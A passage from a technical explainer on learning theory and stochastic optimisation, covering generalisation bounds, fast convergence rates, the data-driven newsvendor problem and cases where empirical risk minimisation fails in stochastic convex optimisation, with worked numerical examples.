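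With 10,000 records, the same difference of 0.024 would lead to a wrong choice less than 1% of the time. But if the difference shrinks to 0.0075, the chance of a mistake is 23% again. At any large *n*, a difference of about 0.75/√n gives a 23% chance of a mistake, so the expected excess loss is 0.23 × 0.75/√n, or 0.17/√n. This is the worst case for a choice between two constant predictions. The expected excess loss is lower for a larger difference because mistakes are rarer, and for a smaller one because each mistake adds less loss.

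Now let the input take *d* equally common values, with a separate choice between A and B for each. Each choice is based on only about n/d records, so the expected excess loss is 0.17√(d/n). Kontorovich and Pinelis prove that for any set of classifiers with VC dimension *d*, and any learning method, some distribution makes the expected excess loss at least about 0.17√(d/n) when *n* is much larger than *d*. With *d* = 10 and 1,000 records, that is 0.017. The best constant they could derive from earlier work was 0.0009, nearly 200 times smaller than theirs. The best constant for the upper bound is still unknown.

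### Losses that jump

Operations researchers usually derived the 1/√n rate for SAA by assuming that the cost changes smoothly, or at least continuously, with the decision. *On rates of convergence for sample average approximations without smoothness* (Nguyen, Westerhout and Guo, 2026) removes that assumption. One of its examples is threshold regression, which fits one line to the records below a cut-off and another to those above it. Moving the cut-off past a record switches that record to the other line, so its loss can jump.

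The argument starts from the familiar result that the excess loss is at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest estimation error over all the candidates. If the solver only gets within *s* of the lowest empirical loss, the bound becomes 2Δ + *s*. Neither bound requires the losses to be continuous or a best decision to exist. For example, if the expected loss is *x* for an order *x* above 0 but 1 for an order of exactly 0, smaller positive orders are always better and none is best. The bounds still limit how far the chosen order's loss is above 0, even though no order attains 0.

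It remains to show that Δ shrinks like 1/√n. Nguyen and colleagues prove this on average under three conditions:

- The regions under the graphs of the loss functions have finite VC dimension.
- A single function with a finite mean square is at least as large as every candidate's loss, in absolute value, on every record.
- The largest error over the candidates, and some related quantities, are measurable, so that they have well-defined probabilities.

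A branch of mathematics called o-minimality gives a way to check the VC condition. Roughly, the condition holds if the loss can be calculated from the parameters and the record with a finite number of arithmetic operations, comparisons and exponentials. This covers the error rate of a neural network with a fixed layout and standard activation functions, but excludes the sine rules with unlimited frequency. For calculations without exponentials, an explicit formula shows that *m* parameters and *t* steps give a VC dimension of at most 4m(t + 2). A linear rule with ten inputs has 11 parameters and takes about 22 steps, so the formula gives a limit of about 1,000, although the true VC dimension is 11.

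The new theory's main advance is that it covers more kinds of problems. For classifiers' error rates, the older VC bounds already gave a 1/√n rate without assuming continuity, and the new theory gives no explicit constants. Its measurability condition can also be hard to check. For neural networks, Nguyen and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is that the data almost never contain an input on which any candidate network's score is exactly zero. This is too strict to be very useful. If we can move continuously from any candidate to any other, a prediction can't change without the score passing through zero, so all the candidates would have to agree on almost every input. Their check for threshold regression is much easier to satisfy.

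### What worst-case bounds leave out

For the retailer with 10,000 days of records, the margin of 7.2 limits the excess cost to 14.4 a day. With demand spread evenly between 0 and 100, the actual average excess is about 0.004. The bound is correct but much larger because it has to hold for every distribution of demand on that range, and this one is far from the worst.

The lower bound has the same limitation. It uses a different distribution for each *n*, and the two error rates move closer together as *n* grows. In practice, the distribution usually stays the same as data accumulate. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, compare the changing and fixed distribution cases for sets of at least three classifiers.

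| Set of classifiers | Excess loss, worst distribution for each *n* | Excess loss, one fixed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Shrinks like 1/√n | Shrinks exponentially |
| Infinite, finite VC dimension | Shrinks like 1/√n | Shrinks faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite VC dimension | Need not shrink | Can shrink arbitrarily slowly |

The rates in the last column have constants that depend on the unknown distribution, so we can't use them to work out how many records are enough. If two candidates' error rates differ by 0.000001, the exponential decline wouldn't be noticeable until there were around a trillion records.

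The bounds can guarantee nothing for models with very many parameters. The SVM in the simulation with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 records has a VC dimension of 4,001, and Seldin's formula gives it a margin of 5.6, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 60 million records, even though the SVM's actual gap with 10,000 was only 0.064.

Better constants can't make a uniform bound useful once a model is flexible enough. Seldin proves that if the candidates can shatter 2*n* points, then for some labelling of those points, the largest gap over the candidates is at least 0.25 on average. The proof generalises the birthday example. Zhao (2026) likewise warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a uniform bound may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly.

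An uninformative bound is not evidence that such a model will do badly, because uniform convergence requires accurate estimates for every candidate, including the many that fit the sample equally well but that the training procedure would never return.

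## When does the chosen decision improve faster than its cost estimate?

Suppose we predict a number *Z* with a single guess *x*, and the loss is the squared error (*x* − *Z*)². If *Z* has mean μ and variance 1, the expected loss of a guess is 1 + (*x* − μ)². The best guess is μ, which has an expected loss of 1. The ERM guess is the average of the *n* recorded values.

With 100 records, that average typically differs from μ by 0.1, which adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected loss. The expected loss therefore averages 1.01 over samples. The empirical loss averages 0.99, because ERM centres the guess on these records. Both averages are within 1/n of the best possible loss, but the empirical loss on any one sample can be much further away. The last column of the table assumes that *Z* is normally distributed.

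| Records | Average excess loss | Standard deviation of the empirical loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |

A hundred times as much data reduces the excess loss a hundredfold and the error in the cost estimate only tenfold. An excess loss that shrinks faster than 1/√n has a **fast rate**.

### Why a small error costs its square

For squared loss, we can see exactly what the sample gets wrong. Write z̄ for the average of the records and s² for their average squared distance from it. Then

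L(*x*) = 1 + (*x* − μ)² and Lₙ(*x*) = s² + (*x* − z̄)².

The two curves are the same parabola in different positions. With 100 records, sampling luck shifts one from the other by about 0.14 vertically and about 0.1 sideways. The vertical shift is the same for every guess, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. The sideways shift does, but the expected loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so choosing a guess that is off by 0.1 raises the expected loss by only 0.01.

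The retailer's problem is similar. If demand is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best order is 75, and an order of *x* costs 0.02(*x* − 75)² a day more than that. After 100 days of records, the SAA order is typically 4.4 units away from 75, which adds about 0.39 to the daily cost, while the standard error of the estimated cost is about 2.2.

Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan (2013), in *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization*, simulated a seller who pays 5 per unit, sells at 6 and recovers 1 for each unsold unit. Demand is exponentially distributed with mean 10, so the best order is 2.23, with an expected profit of 1.07. Across 1,000 samples of 270 demands each, the order chosen by sample average approximation (SAA) had a standard deviation of 0.31, and the estimated profit had a standard deviation of 0.17. Given the curvature of the profit function, order errors of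 that size reduce expected profit by only about 0.02 on average.

The cost estimate's average bias also shrinks quickly here, so the slow part of its error is random fluctuation. One formula for uniform demand shows that the retailer's estimated cost is too low by 37.5/(*n* + 1) on average when *n* is a multiple of four. The bias shrinks this quickly because there is one best decision. If several decisions tie for best and their estimates vary separately, the bias shrinks only like 1/√*n*.

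### Strong convexity

A function is λ-**strongly convex** if it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola (λ/2)*x*². The squared loss has λ = 2, and the retailer's expected cost has λ = 0.04. The fast rate then follows in three steps:

1. At the decision ERM chooses, the empirical loss has a slope of about zero. Any slope of the *expected* loss there is therefore an error in an average of *n* slopes, one per record. Its typical size is s/√n, where s is now the standard deviation of a single record's slope.
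2. A strongly convex function with slope *g* at some point is at most g²/(2λ) above its minimum there.
3. The excess loss is therefore at most about s²/(2λn).

On any one day, ordering another unit saves the retailer 3 if demand is above the order and costs 1 if it isn't. At an order of 75, the slope of the day's cost has variance 3. The formula gives 3/(0.08*n*), or 37.5/*n*, which is about 0.004 for 10,000 days.

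The first step is not quite a proof, because the same records determine both the slopes and x̂. Huang and Wang complete it by showing that, for losses without heavy tails, the slopes of the empirical and expected losses are within about √(d/n) of each other at every decision at once, where *d* is the number of parameters in the decision. Squaring this gives an excess loss of order d/n, compared with √(d/n) in general.

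Comparing the heights of the two curves can't give this rate. A sideways shift of 0.1 changes the parabola's height by about 0.6 at a guess 3 units from μ, so the largest error over all guesses still shrinks only like 1/√n. Huang and Wang's bound allows larger errors for worse decisions. It limits each decision's excess loss to twice its excess on the sample plus a term of order d/n. ERM's decision has no excess on the sample, so only the d/n term remains.

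### The Bernstein condition

Classifiers' error rates have no slopes to compare, but a condition on variances can give the same rate. For a candidate *x*, let *D* = ℓ(*x*, *Z*) − ℓ(*x*₀, *Z*) be how much more it loses than the best candidate on one draw. The mean of *D* is the candidate's excess loss, E. The **Bernstein condition** requires, for some constant B and every candidate,

variance of *D* ≤ B × E.

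A candidate whose average loss is close to the best candidate's must also have nearly the same loss as the best candidate on almost every draw.

ERM can prefer *x* to *x*₀ only if the average of *D* over the sample is zero or less, which is at least E below the true average. The standard error of the sample average is at most √(BE/n). A mistake is therefore likely only if E is at most a few times √(BE/n), which means E is at most of order B/n. This is van der Laan's derivation in outline.

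For the squared loss, *D* has mean (*x* − μ)² and variance 4(*x* − μ)², so B is 4. With 100 records, a guess that is 0.1 too high has an excess loss of 0.01, and the standard error of the comparison is 0.02. This guess can easily have a lower average loss than μ on the sample. A guess that is 0.5 too high has an excess loss of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.1, so it beats μ on the sample only if the estimated excess is more than 2.5 standard errors too low.

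With many candidates, the bound must also account for the number of comparisons. Van der Laan warns that a rate of 1/n is generally unachievable when the set of candidates is too rich to describe with a fixed number of parameters.

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) lists three cases in which the condition holds. Two are strongly convex losses that change at a limited rate as the decision changes, and classification when some candidate never makes a mistake. In the classification case, *D* is 0 or 1, so its variance is at most its mean and B is 1.

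In this second case, a perfect rule is among the candidates, so ERM returns a rule that makes no mistakes on the sample. A classifier with error rate ε gets all *n* records right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 records, there is at least a 95% chance that every candidate with an error rate above 0.0099 makes a mistake on the sample, in which case the excess loss of ERM's choice is at most 0.0099. The best limit from uniform convergence, which doesn't assume a perfect rule, was 0.116.

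The third case is the margin assumption of Mammen and Tsybakov, which limits how often the label is close to a coin toss given the input. It explains how a fast rate can coexist with the lower bound of order 1/√n for any method. That bound came from a choice between "always A" and "always B" when the two error rates differ by about 0.75/√n. The variance of *D* is then about 1, so B must be at least √n/0.75, and B/n shrinks only like 1/√n. If the difference between the error rates stays fixed as *n* grows, B also stays fixed, and B/n shrinks like 1/n.

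If the variance of *D* is at most a constant times E^α, with α between 0 and 1, the same argument gives an intermediate rate of *n* to the power −1/(2 − α). Huang and Wang report this rate, up to logarithms, for sets of candidates with finite VC dimension. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) notes that bounded losses always satisfy the condition with α = 0, which gives the usual rate of 1/√n.

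### Guarantees that almost every sample meets

Even if the excess loss averages 1/n across samples, it could be much larger on an occasional sample. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2009 that ERM's average excess loss is at most of order G²/(λn) when each record's loss is λ-strongly convex and changes by at most G per unit change in the decision. Markov's inequality is the simplest way to turn this into a bound that fails with probability at most δ, but it multiplies the bound by 1/δ.

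Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy replaced 1/δ with ln(1/δ) in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021), but their bound had an extra factor of ln *n*. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed that factor in *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026). The table leaves out constants.

| Proof | Factor multiplying G²/(λn) | Value for δ = 0.001 and n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average bound with Markov's inequality | 1/δ | 1,000 |
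| Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy | ln *n* × ln(1/δ) | 64 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | ln(1/δ) | 6.9 |

The new bound doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, although G may grow with that number. The retailer's cost on any single day consists of two straight lines, so it isn't strongly convex and this version of the theorem doesn't apply.

Their proof uses **stability**, which limits how far the loss of the chosen decision can change when we replace one record. Predicting a mean is very stable, since replacing one record out of *n* moves the average by only 1/n of the change in that record. If losses lie between 0 and M and replacing a record changes them by at most γ, the generalisation gap is at most of order

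γ ln(1/δ) + M √( ln(1/δ) / n ).

Even when γ is as small as 1/n, the second term shrinks only at the rate 1/√n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove that no better bound holds for every stable method with bounded losses. The excess loss can shrink faster because most of the sampling error affects the chosen decision and the best one equally. Under the Bernstein condition, their bound on ERM's excess loss is of order (γ + (M + B)/n) ln(1/δ).

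They also obtain an excess loss of order 1/n² when there is very little noise. In the slope formula s²/(2λn), this happens when s², the variance of a single record's slope near the best decision, is no more than about 1/n. For example, if *Z* has variance 0.01 instead of 1, the average of 100 records has an excess loss of 0.0001.

For a fixed distribution with some noise, the variance doesn't fall as we collect more records, so the rate eventually returns to 1/n. The low-noise result is therefore most useful for models that can fit the truth almost perfectly. It also requires smooth losses and enough records.

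### Demand near the best order

The retailer's fast rate depends on how often demand is close to the best order. The curvature of the expected cost is (b + h) times the density of demand, so the cost curves only where demand has positive density. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (Chen and Ma, 2024) derives the rate for every degree of scarcity of demands near the best order.

Let F(*x*) be the probability that demand is at most *x*. The best order *x*₀ is where F reaches q, the required probability of meeting demand. Chen and Ma's condition on orders near *x*₀ is

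|*x* − *x*₀| ≤ (1/γ) |F(*x*) − q|^(1/(β + 1)),

where γ is now a positive constant. The exponent β measures how flat F can be around the best order. If the density of demand is positive there, F crosses q at an angle and β is 0. If the density falls to zero in proportion to the distance from *x*₀, β is 1. Letting β go to infinity removes the restriction.

The proof takes only a few lines. SAA chooses its order so that the share of past demands at or below it is about q. With *n* records, that share is within about 1/√n of F at every possible order, so F(x̂) is within about 1/√n of q. The condition then limits how far x̂ can be from *x*₀. The excess cost is at most (b + h) times the product of these two errors, which gives a rate of

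n^(−(β + 2)/(2β + 2)).

| β | Excess cost shrinks like | Reduction from 100 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/n | 100-fold |
| 1 | n^(−3/4) | 32-fold |
| 2 | n^(−2/3) | 22-fold |
| Infinite | 1/√n | 10-fold |

The excess cost therefore falls more *slowly* as *n* grows when the cost curve is flatter around its minimum. A given error in the order then costs less, but the best order is also harder to estimate from the records. When β is 1 and *n* is 10,000, the error in the order is on the scale of 0.1 and the excess cost is on the scale of 0.1³, or 0.001. When β is 0, the error is on the scale of 0.01 and the excess cost is on the scale of 0.0001.

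No other method has a better worst-case rate than SAA, even one that uses β and γ. SAA can choose an order without these numbers, but the retailer needs them to calculate a guarantee. If the retailer knows that the density is at least 0.01 everywhere from 0 to 100, Chen and Ma's formula limits the excess cost after 10,000 days to 0.074 a day, with 95% confidence. The uniform convergence argument limited it to 14.4.

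The chosen decision improves most slowly when demand has a wide gap around the best order. Suppose demand is always either 20 or 80, and the probability of 20 is either 0.7467 or 0.7533. The best order is 80 in the first case and 20 in the second, and even with 10,000 records, empirical risk minimisation chooses the wrong one about 23% of the time. The average excess cost is 0.18 a day, compared with 0.004 for evenly spread demand.

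Chen and Ma's introduction also associates infinite β with any jump in F at the best order, which is too broad under their own definition. If demand were 20 with probability 0.9, F would jump well past 0.75 at 20, and the condition would hold with β = 0. SAA would then almost always order exactly 20.

When the density is positive, its size still matters. *Regret Optimality of Sample Average Approximation for Data-Driven Newsvendor Problems* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studies a retailer who reorders every day using all the demands so far. If the density is at least *a* everywhere in the range of possible orders, the total excess cost over T days is at most of order (ln T)/*a*, and no method has a better worst-case guarantee. Halving *a* therefore doubles this bound. The logarithm comes from adding up daily excess costs of order 1/n, so the first 100 days add about as much excess cost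 as the next 9,900. If the density is at least *a* only within some distance of the best order, that distance affects the excess cost in the early days but not the long-run rate. The paper also reports a possible flaw in the proof of a widely cited lower bound from 2013, because it found a method that beats the bound on the examples used to prove it.

### A few options with a clear winner

Many decisions are choices between separate options, such as sites for a warehouse. For these decisions, the chance that ERM fails to find the best option can fall exponentially as the sample grows. Kleywegt, Shapiro and Homem-de-Mello study such problems in *The sample average approximation method for stochastic discrete optimization*.

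Suppose there are *k* options with losses between 0 and 1, and the best has an expected loss at least Δ below every other. If every estimate is within Δ/2 of the truth, the best option also has the lowest estimate. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, applied to errors of Δ/2, then give

P(ERM chooses wrongly) ≤ 2k exp(−nΔ²/2).

For 1,000 options and a lead of Δ = 0.1, this gives the limits below. The last column assumes the best option's loss has a standard deviation of 0.5.

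| Records | Limit on the chance of a wrong choice | Standard error of the best option's estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.011 |
| 3,000 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| 4,000 | 0.000004 | 0.008 |

Doubling the records from 2,000 to 4,000 divides the upper bound on the probability of choosing the wrong option by about 22,000, but reduces the standard error of the cost estimate by only 29%. Once ERM consistently chooses the right option, more records improve only the estimate of that option's cost.

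In the preprint of the paper, Kleywegt and Shapiro also prove the exponential decline for unbounded losses, provided very large losses are exponentially rare. They consider the result mainly of theoretical value, because the rate of decline depends on Δ and the distribution of the losses, which nobody knows before solving the problem. Reaching the same limits with a lead of 0.01 instead of 0.1 would take 100 times as many records.

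One of their examples shows how long the decline can take to start, even with only three options. We can think of them as selling insurance, buying a lottery ticket and doing nothing, with a rare event that has a probability of 1 in 1,001:

| Option | Usual result | Result if the rare event happens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell insurance | Gain 1 | Lose 2,000 | Lose about 1 |
| Buy a ticket | Lose 2 | Gain 1,000 | Lose about 1 |
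| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doing nothing is clearly best, but ERM never chooses it with 500 records or fewer. This is because selling insurance looks profitable if the rare event is missing from the sample, and buying a ticket looks profitable if the event occurs even once.

A finite number of possible outcomes can have the same effect as a finite list of options when the loss is piecewise linear. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan repeated their simulation with demand equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, for which every order from 2 to 3 is optimal. In each of 1,000 samples of 270 demands, the SAA order was either 2 or 3, so its excess loss was zero, although the profit estimates still varied widely.

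### When only the worst outcomes count

The fast rates above apply to average loss. They can disappear for a decision-maker who judges by the worst outcomes and also counts the sample-risk premium, the penalty for a decision that varies from sample to sample. In *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, Besbes and Rieger compare this premium with the rest of the excess, which is found by judging the chosen decision on future outcomes alone and averaging over samples.

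A simple example compares two options by their average loss in the worst half of cases. The safe option always has a loss of 1. The risky option has a loss of 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its worst half also averages 1. Suppose someone picks the safe option if the risky option's first recorded loss is 2, and the risky option otherwise. Their future loss is then 2 with probability 3/16, 1 with probability 4/16 and 0 with probability 9/16. The worst half of this distribution averages 1.25, compared with 1 for either option alone.

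The premium can shrink more slowly than the rest of the excess. Besbes and Rieger consider a seller who buys at 0.5 and sells at 1, with demand spread evenly between 0 and 1, and who wants the highest average profit in the worst tenth of cases. The best order is 0.05, which earns 0.0125 on that measure. SAA does as follows:

| Past demands | Excess from future demand alone | Sample-risk premium | Premium's share of the total |
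|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.0023 | 0.0074 | 76% |
| 430 | 0.00057 | 0.0046 | 89% |
| 1,630 | 0.00015 | 0.0026 | 95% |
| 6,430 | 0.00004 | 0.0013 | 97% |

The excess from future demand alone shrinks like 1/n, but the premium shrinks only like 1/√n. When demand is at least as large as the order, the seller sells out and the profit is exactly half the order. After a sample with low demand, the order is too small, so even a day of high demand brings little profit and can count among the worst tenth of cases overall. The premium is therefore proportional to the spread of the orders across samples, which shrinks like 1/√n, rather than to the square of that spread.

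For smoother losses, both parts can shrink at a rate of 1/n, but the premium may still be larger. In simulations with squared loss and the worst 5% of cases, the premium made up 74% to 94% of the total excess.

Guarantees that cover every demand distribution on a bounded interval also become weaker. *Beyond Expected Profit* proves that, on this measure of risk, no method can guarantee an excess that shrinks faster than *n* to the power −1/4, compared with 1/√n for average cost. Halving the guaranteed excess therefore takes 16 times as much data, rather than four times. SAA doesn't achieve even this slower rate, because for some demand distributions its premium doesn't approach zero as the data grows. These slower rates matter to a chain that sets orders separately for hundreds of shops and worries about its worst overall results, but a seller who judges an order only by the demand still to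 come can ignore the premium.

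## When does empirical risk minimisation fail on a learnable problem?

If any method can learn a classification problem at a rate that holds for every distribution, ERM can learn it too. Such a problem must have finite VC dimension, which is enough for ERM to work. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues proved in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010) that this guarantee for ERM does not extend to losses in general. On some problems, ERM keeps choosing bad decisions however much data it has, while other simple methods succeed.

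Their examples belong to **stochastic convex optimisation**. A decision is a list of *d* numbers whose squares sum to at most 1, so the candidates fill a ball of radius 1. The loss on each record is convex, meaning its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. Its slope is at most 1, so moving the decision by some distance changes the loss by at most that distance.

Two standard methods achieve an excess loss of order 1/√n on every such problem, in any number of dimensions. One is regularised ERM with a penalty on the decision's length. The other is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes through the records once and takes a small step downhill on each record's loss. The guarantee for plain ERM is only of order d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithms, which is useless when d is larger than n. On some problems, an exact minimiser does have an excess loss of that order.

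### Directions that no record covers

Suppose a machine has 1,024 dials, and the right setting for each is 0. An engineer who doesn't know this runs tests. Each test uses a random half of the dials and reveals their right settings. The loss is the distance between those dials' actual settings and the right ones.

After ten runs, each dial has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being unused, so there is a 63% chance that at least one dial is unused. Turning that dial to 1 and leaving the rest at 0 gives an empirical loss of 0, the lowest possible. But half of all future runs will use that dial, so the expected loss is 0.5.

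Leaving every dial at 0 also gives an empirical loss of 0, so ERM might still choose well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by using infinitely many dials and adding a small penalty to the loss, 0.01 × 2⁻ⁱ × (setting − 1)² for dial *i*. ERM then has a unique solution, with an expected loss of at least 0.5, whereas leaving all the dials at 0 gives an expected loss of 0.01. The penalty is tiny for most dials, but it is the only part of the empirical loss that depends on the unused dials, so ERM turns them until the decision reaches its maximum length.

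This failure doesn't occur with every convex loss. If the loss depends on the decision only through a linear prediction, as in logistic regression with bounded inputs and coefficients, uniform convergence holds in any number of dimensions, so ERM works.

### Stability of regularised ERM

Regularised ERM minimises Lₙ(*x*) + (λ/2)|*x*|², where |*x*| is the length of the decision. The penalty makes the solution stable. To show this, we compare the solutions x̂ and x̂′ before and after replacing one record.

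1. On the original sample, the penalised loss of x̂′ is at most (2/n)|x̂ − x̂′| above the minimum, because only one record differs and slopes are at most 1.
2. The penalty makes the objective λ-strongly convex, so the penalised loss of x̂′ is at least (λ/2)|x̂ − x̂′|² above the minimum.
3. The distance |x̂ − x̂′| is therefore at most 4/(λn), and the loss on any record changes by no more than that.

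The generalisation gap therefore averages at most 4/(λn). The penalty adds at most λ/2, so the average excess loss is at most λ/2 + 4/(λn). Setting λ to √(8/n) gives a bound of about 2.8/√n. With 10,000 records the bound is about 0.028, however many numbers the decision consists of.

A limit on the decision's length could not replace the penalty, because the limit would have to shrink to 0 as data accumulate if every dial belongs at 0, but would have to be 1 if one dial belongs at 1. The penalty keeps unused dials near 0, but the records can outweigh it when they show that a dial belongs at 1. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that a problem with bounded losses is learnable exactly when some stable method comes close to minimising the empirical loss.

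### A few dimensions per record are enough

This failure requires 1,024 dimensions with ten records and about 10³⁰ with a hundred. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) reduced the requirement to six dimensions per record.

A ball in *d* dimensions has room for 2^(d/6) directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart, which is 1,024 directions when *d* = 60. Each record contains a random half of them. The loss is the larger of 0.5 and the furthest distance that the decision extends along any direction in the record. A decision of length 1 along one of the directions has a loss of 1 if the record contains that direction and 0.5 if it doesn't, so its expected loss is 0.75. The centre of the ball always has a loss of 0.5.

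After ten records, there is again a 63% chance that some direction has not appeared. If so, the decision along that direction has the lowest possible empirical loss, but its excess loss is 0.25.

Feldman shows that ERM can fail in a similar way when the losses are smooth, though the excess is only 1/128, and that penalising the sum of the absolute values of the decision's numbers doesn't prevent this. If the losses stay between 0 and 1 but can be arbitrarily steep, ERM can fail in two dimensions at any sample size, because any number of narrow ridges can fit around a circle.

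Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that exact minimisers have excess loss of at most order *d*/*n* + 1/√*n*, up to logarithms. The table shows how many records this implies for an excess loss of ε = 0.01 with *d* = 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Goal | Order | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates for all decisions | d/ε² | 10,000,000 |
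| Low excess loss for every exact minimiser | d/ε + 1/ε² | 110,000 |
| Low excess loss for regularised ERM or one pass of SGD | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

The proof subtracts from each record's loss its tangent at the best decision. The loss is convex, so the remainder is never negative. In the simplest case, where the best decision is inside the ball, the average remainder equals the candidate's excess loss. A bounded, non-negative quantity with a small average also has a small variance, so by Bernstein's inequality, only about 1/ε records are needed to detect an excess of ε in one candidate. Covering all candidates at once multiplies that number by about *d*. The tangents are linear, so about 1/ε² records are enough to control their errors in any number of dimensions.

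### Problems on which every near-exact minimiser is bad

In Feldman's example, the centre of the ball is also an exact minimiser, and it has low excess loss. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed a problem with *d* = 6*n* on which all minimisers can do badly at once. With probability at least one half, every decision whose empirical loss is within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess loss above a constant that doesn't shrink as *n* grows.

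There are 2*n* equally likely records, so a sample of *n* leaves out at least half of them. The decision has two parts, and the loss pulls the first towards a code for the records in the sample. A convex term that links the two parts then pulls the second towards a direction that adds no loss on those records but a large loss on all the others, which make up at least half of future records.

The link is necessary because the bad direction differs from sample to sample. Adding random linear terms to the losses wouldn't push ERM towards that direction, because averages of linear terms are accurate in all directions at once.

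With 10,000 records, n^(−3/2) is 0.000001. Regularised ERM avoids this failure because it stops at an empirical loss about 1/√n, or 0.01, above the minimum. It is an open question whether all decisions that minimise empirical loss to some accuracy between these two values can be bad. The losses in this problem are strongly convex, but λ is only about n^(−3/2), so the fast-rate bound of order 1/(λn) is about √n and guarantees nothing.

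The constant is very small. For near-exact minimisers, the formulas give a lower bound on the excess loss of under 0.00005, though the actual excess may be much larger. The upper bound for regularised ERM, 2.8/√n, doesn't fall below 0.00005 until there are more than three billion records.

The problem is also a constructed worst case, so it doesn't show that minimisers of ordinary convex losses do badly. Burla and Livni accept this but reply that SGD and regularised ERM succeed on every problem of this kind, including this one, so the success of these methods can't be due to a property that all minimisers share.

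### Long runs of gradient descent

Gradient descent moves downhill on the average loss over the whole sample, so a long enough run with small steps nearly minimises the empirical loss. After *T* steps of size η, it has travelled a distance of at most ηT. Burla and Livni prove that, once ηT exceeds √n, some problem with *d* = 6*n* gives gradient descent an excess loss of at least order

√(ηT / n^(3/2)), up to a maximum of order 1,

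with probability at least one half. With 10,000 records, this is of order 0.01 when ηT is 100, 0.1 when it is 10,000, and 1 when it is a million. Stopping at 100 is safe if the steps are small enough. For example, 100 million steps of size 0.000001 guarantee an excess loss of order 1/√n. Stopping early therefore protects against overfitting much as a penalty does.

An earlier paper, *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024), showed that gradient descent tuned to minimise the empirical loss can overfit when *d* is of order n². *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) lowered the required dimension to order *n*, with an excess loss of order η√T. For a fixed ηT, smaller steps reduce this excess but not the excess in the new bound. The best known upper bound on the generalisation gap is of order η√T +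 ηT/n, which is already useless at ηT = 10,000, so the true rate for long runs is still uncertain.

SGD can deteriorate much sooner. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that steps of size 1/√n, which are ideal for one pass through the records, can lead to an excess loss of order 1 after a second pass. During the first pass, each record is new when SGD uses it, so the step is an unbiased estimate of the downhill direction for the *expected* loss. By the second pass, the current decision already depends on every record, and that dependence can move it towards a bad minimiser.

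From the second pass on, the worst-case excess loss is of order 1/(ηT) + η√T, where η is the step size and T is the total number of steps. With 10,000 records and two passes, the best step size is about 0.0006, which gives an excess loss of 0.17, compared with 0.01 for a single pass. Reducing it to about 0.02 takes 10,000 passes with a step size of 0.000001.

After a single pass, however, SGD can produce a nearly optimal decision that has a much *higher* loss on the records SGD used than on new ones.

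These results for gradient descent and repeated passes use losses with kinks. With smooth losses, the generalisation gap after T steps of size η on n examples is at most of order ηT/n. For two passes with steps of size 1/√n, this is of order 1/√n, so such rapid overfitting can't happen. Whether the new lower bound for long runs extends to smooth losses is an open question. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the effect of repeated text on language models has to be measured.

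### A quadratic with no minimiser

ERM can fail in one dimension if the decision can be any real number. Jiang and Pananjady (2026), in *Instance-optimal stochastic convex optimization*, consider the loss ½*ax*² + *bx*, where *a* and *b* are independent normal variables with means 1 and −1, each with variance 1. The expected loss is ½*x*² − *x*, so the best decision is *x* = 1.

The loss on a single record curves downwards if *a* is negative. If the average of *a* over the sample is negative, the empirical loss does too, and it has no minimum because larger decisions always look better. This has a positive probability at every sample size:

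| Records | Chance that no minimiser exists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.08% |
| 100 | Less than 1 in 10²³ |

Even when a minimiser exists, it can be enormous if the average of *a* is barely above zero. This happens often enough to make the expected squared error infinite for every *n*. With 100 records, though, the excess loss is typically about 0.01, and restricting decisions to between −10 and 10 would make that expectation finite.

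### Double descent

In the examples with dials and directions, fitting the sample exactly did harm because future losses depended heavily on directions the sample left undetermined. If future losses hardly depend on those directions, a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well, which is called **benign overfitting**. Bartlett, Long and colleagues studied it in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) to help explain why neural networks that fit every label in a set of images, including many wrong labels, still classified new images reasonably well.

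Linear regression predicts a number using a linear function with one coefficient for each of *d* inputs. If *d* is larger than the sample size *n*, many sets of coefficients usually fit the sample exactly, so ERM needs a rule for choosing among them. The standard rule chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent on the squared loss converges to the same set if every coefficient starts at zero.

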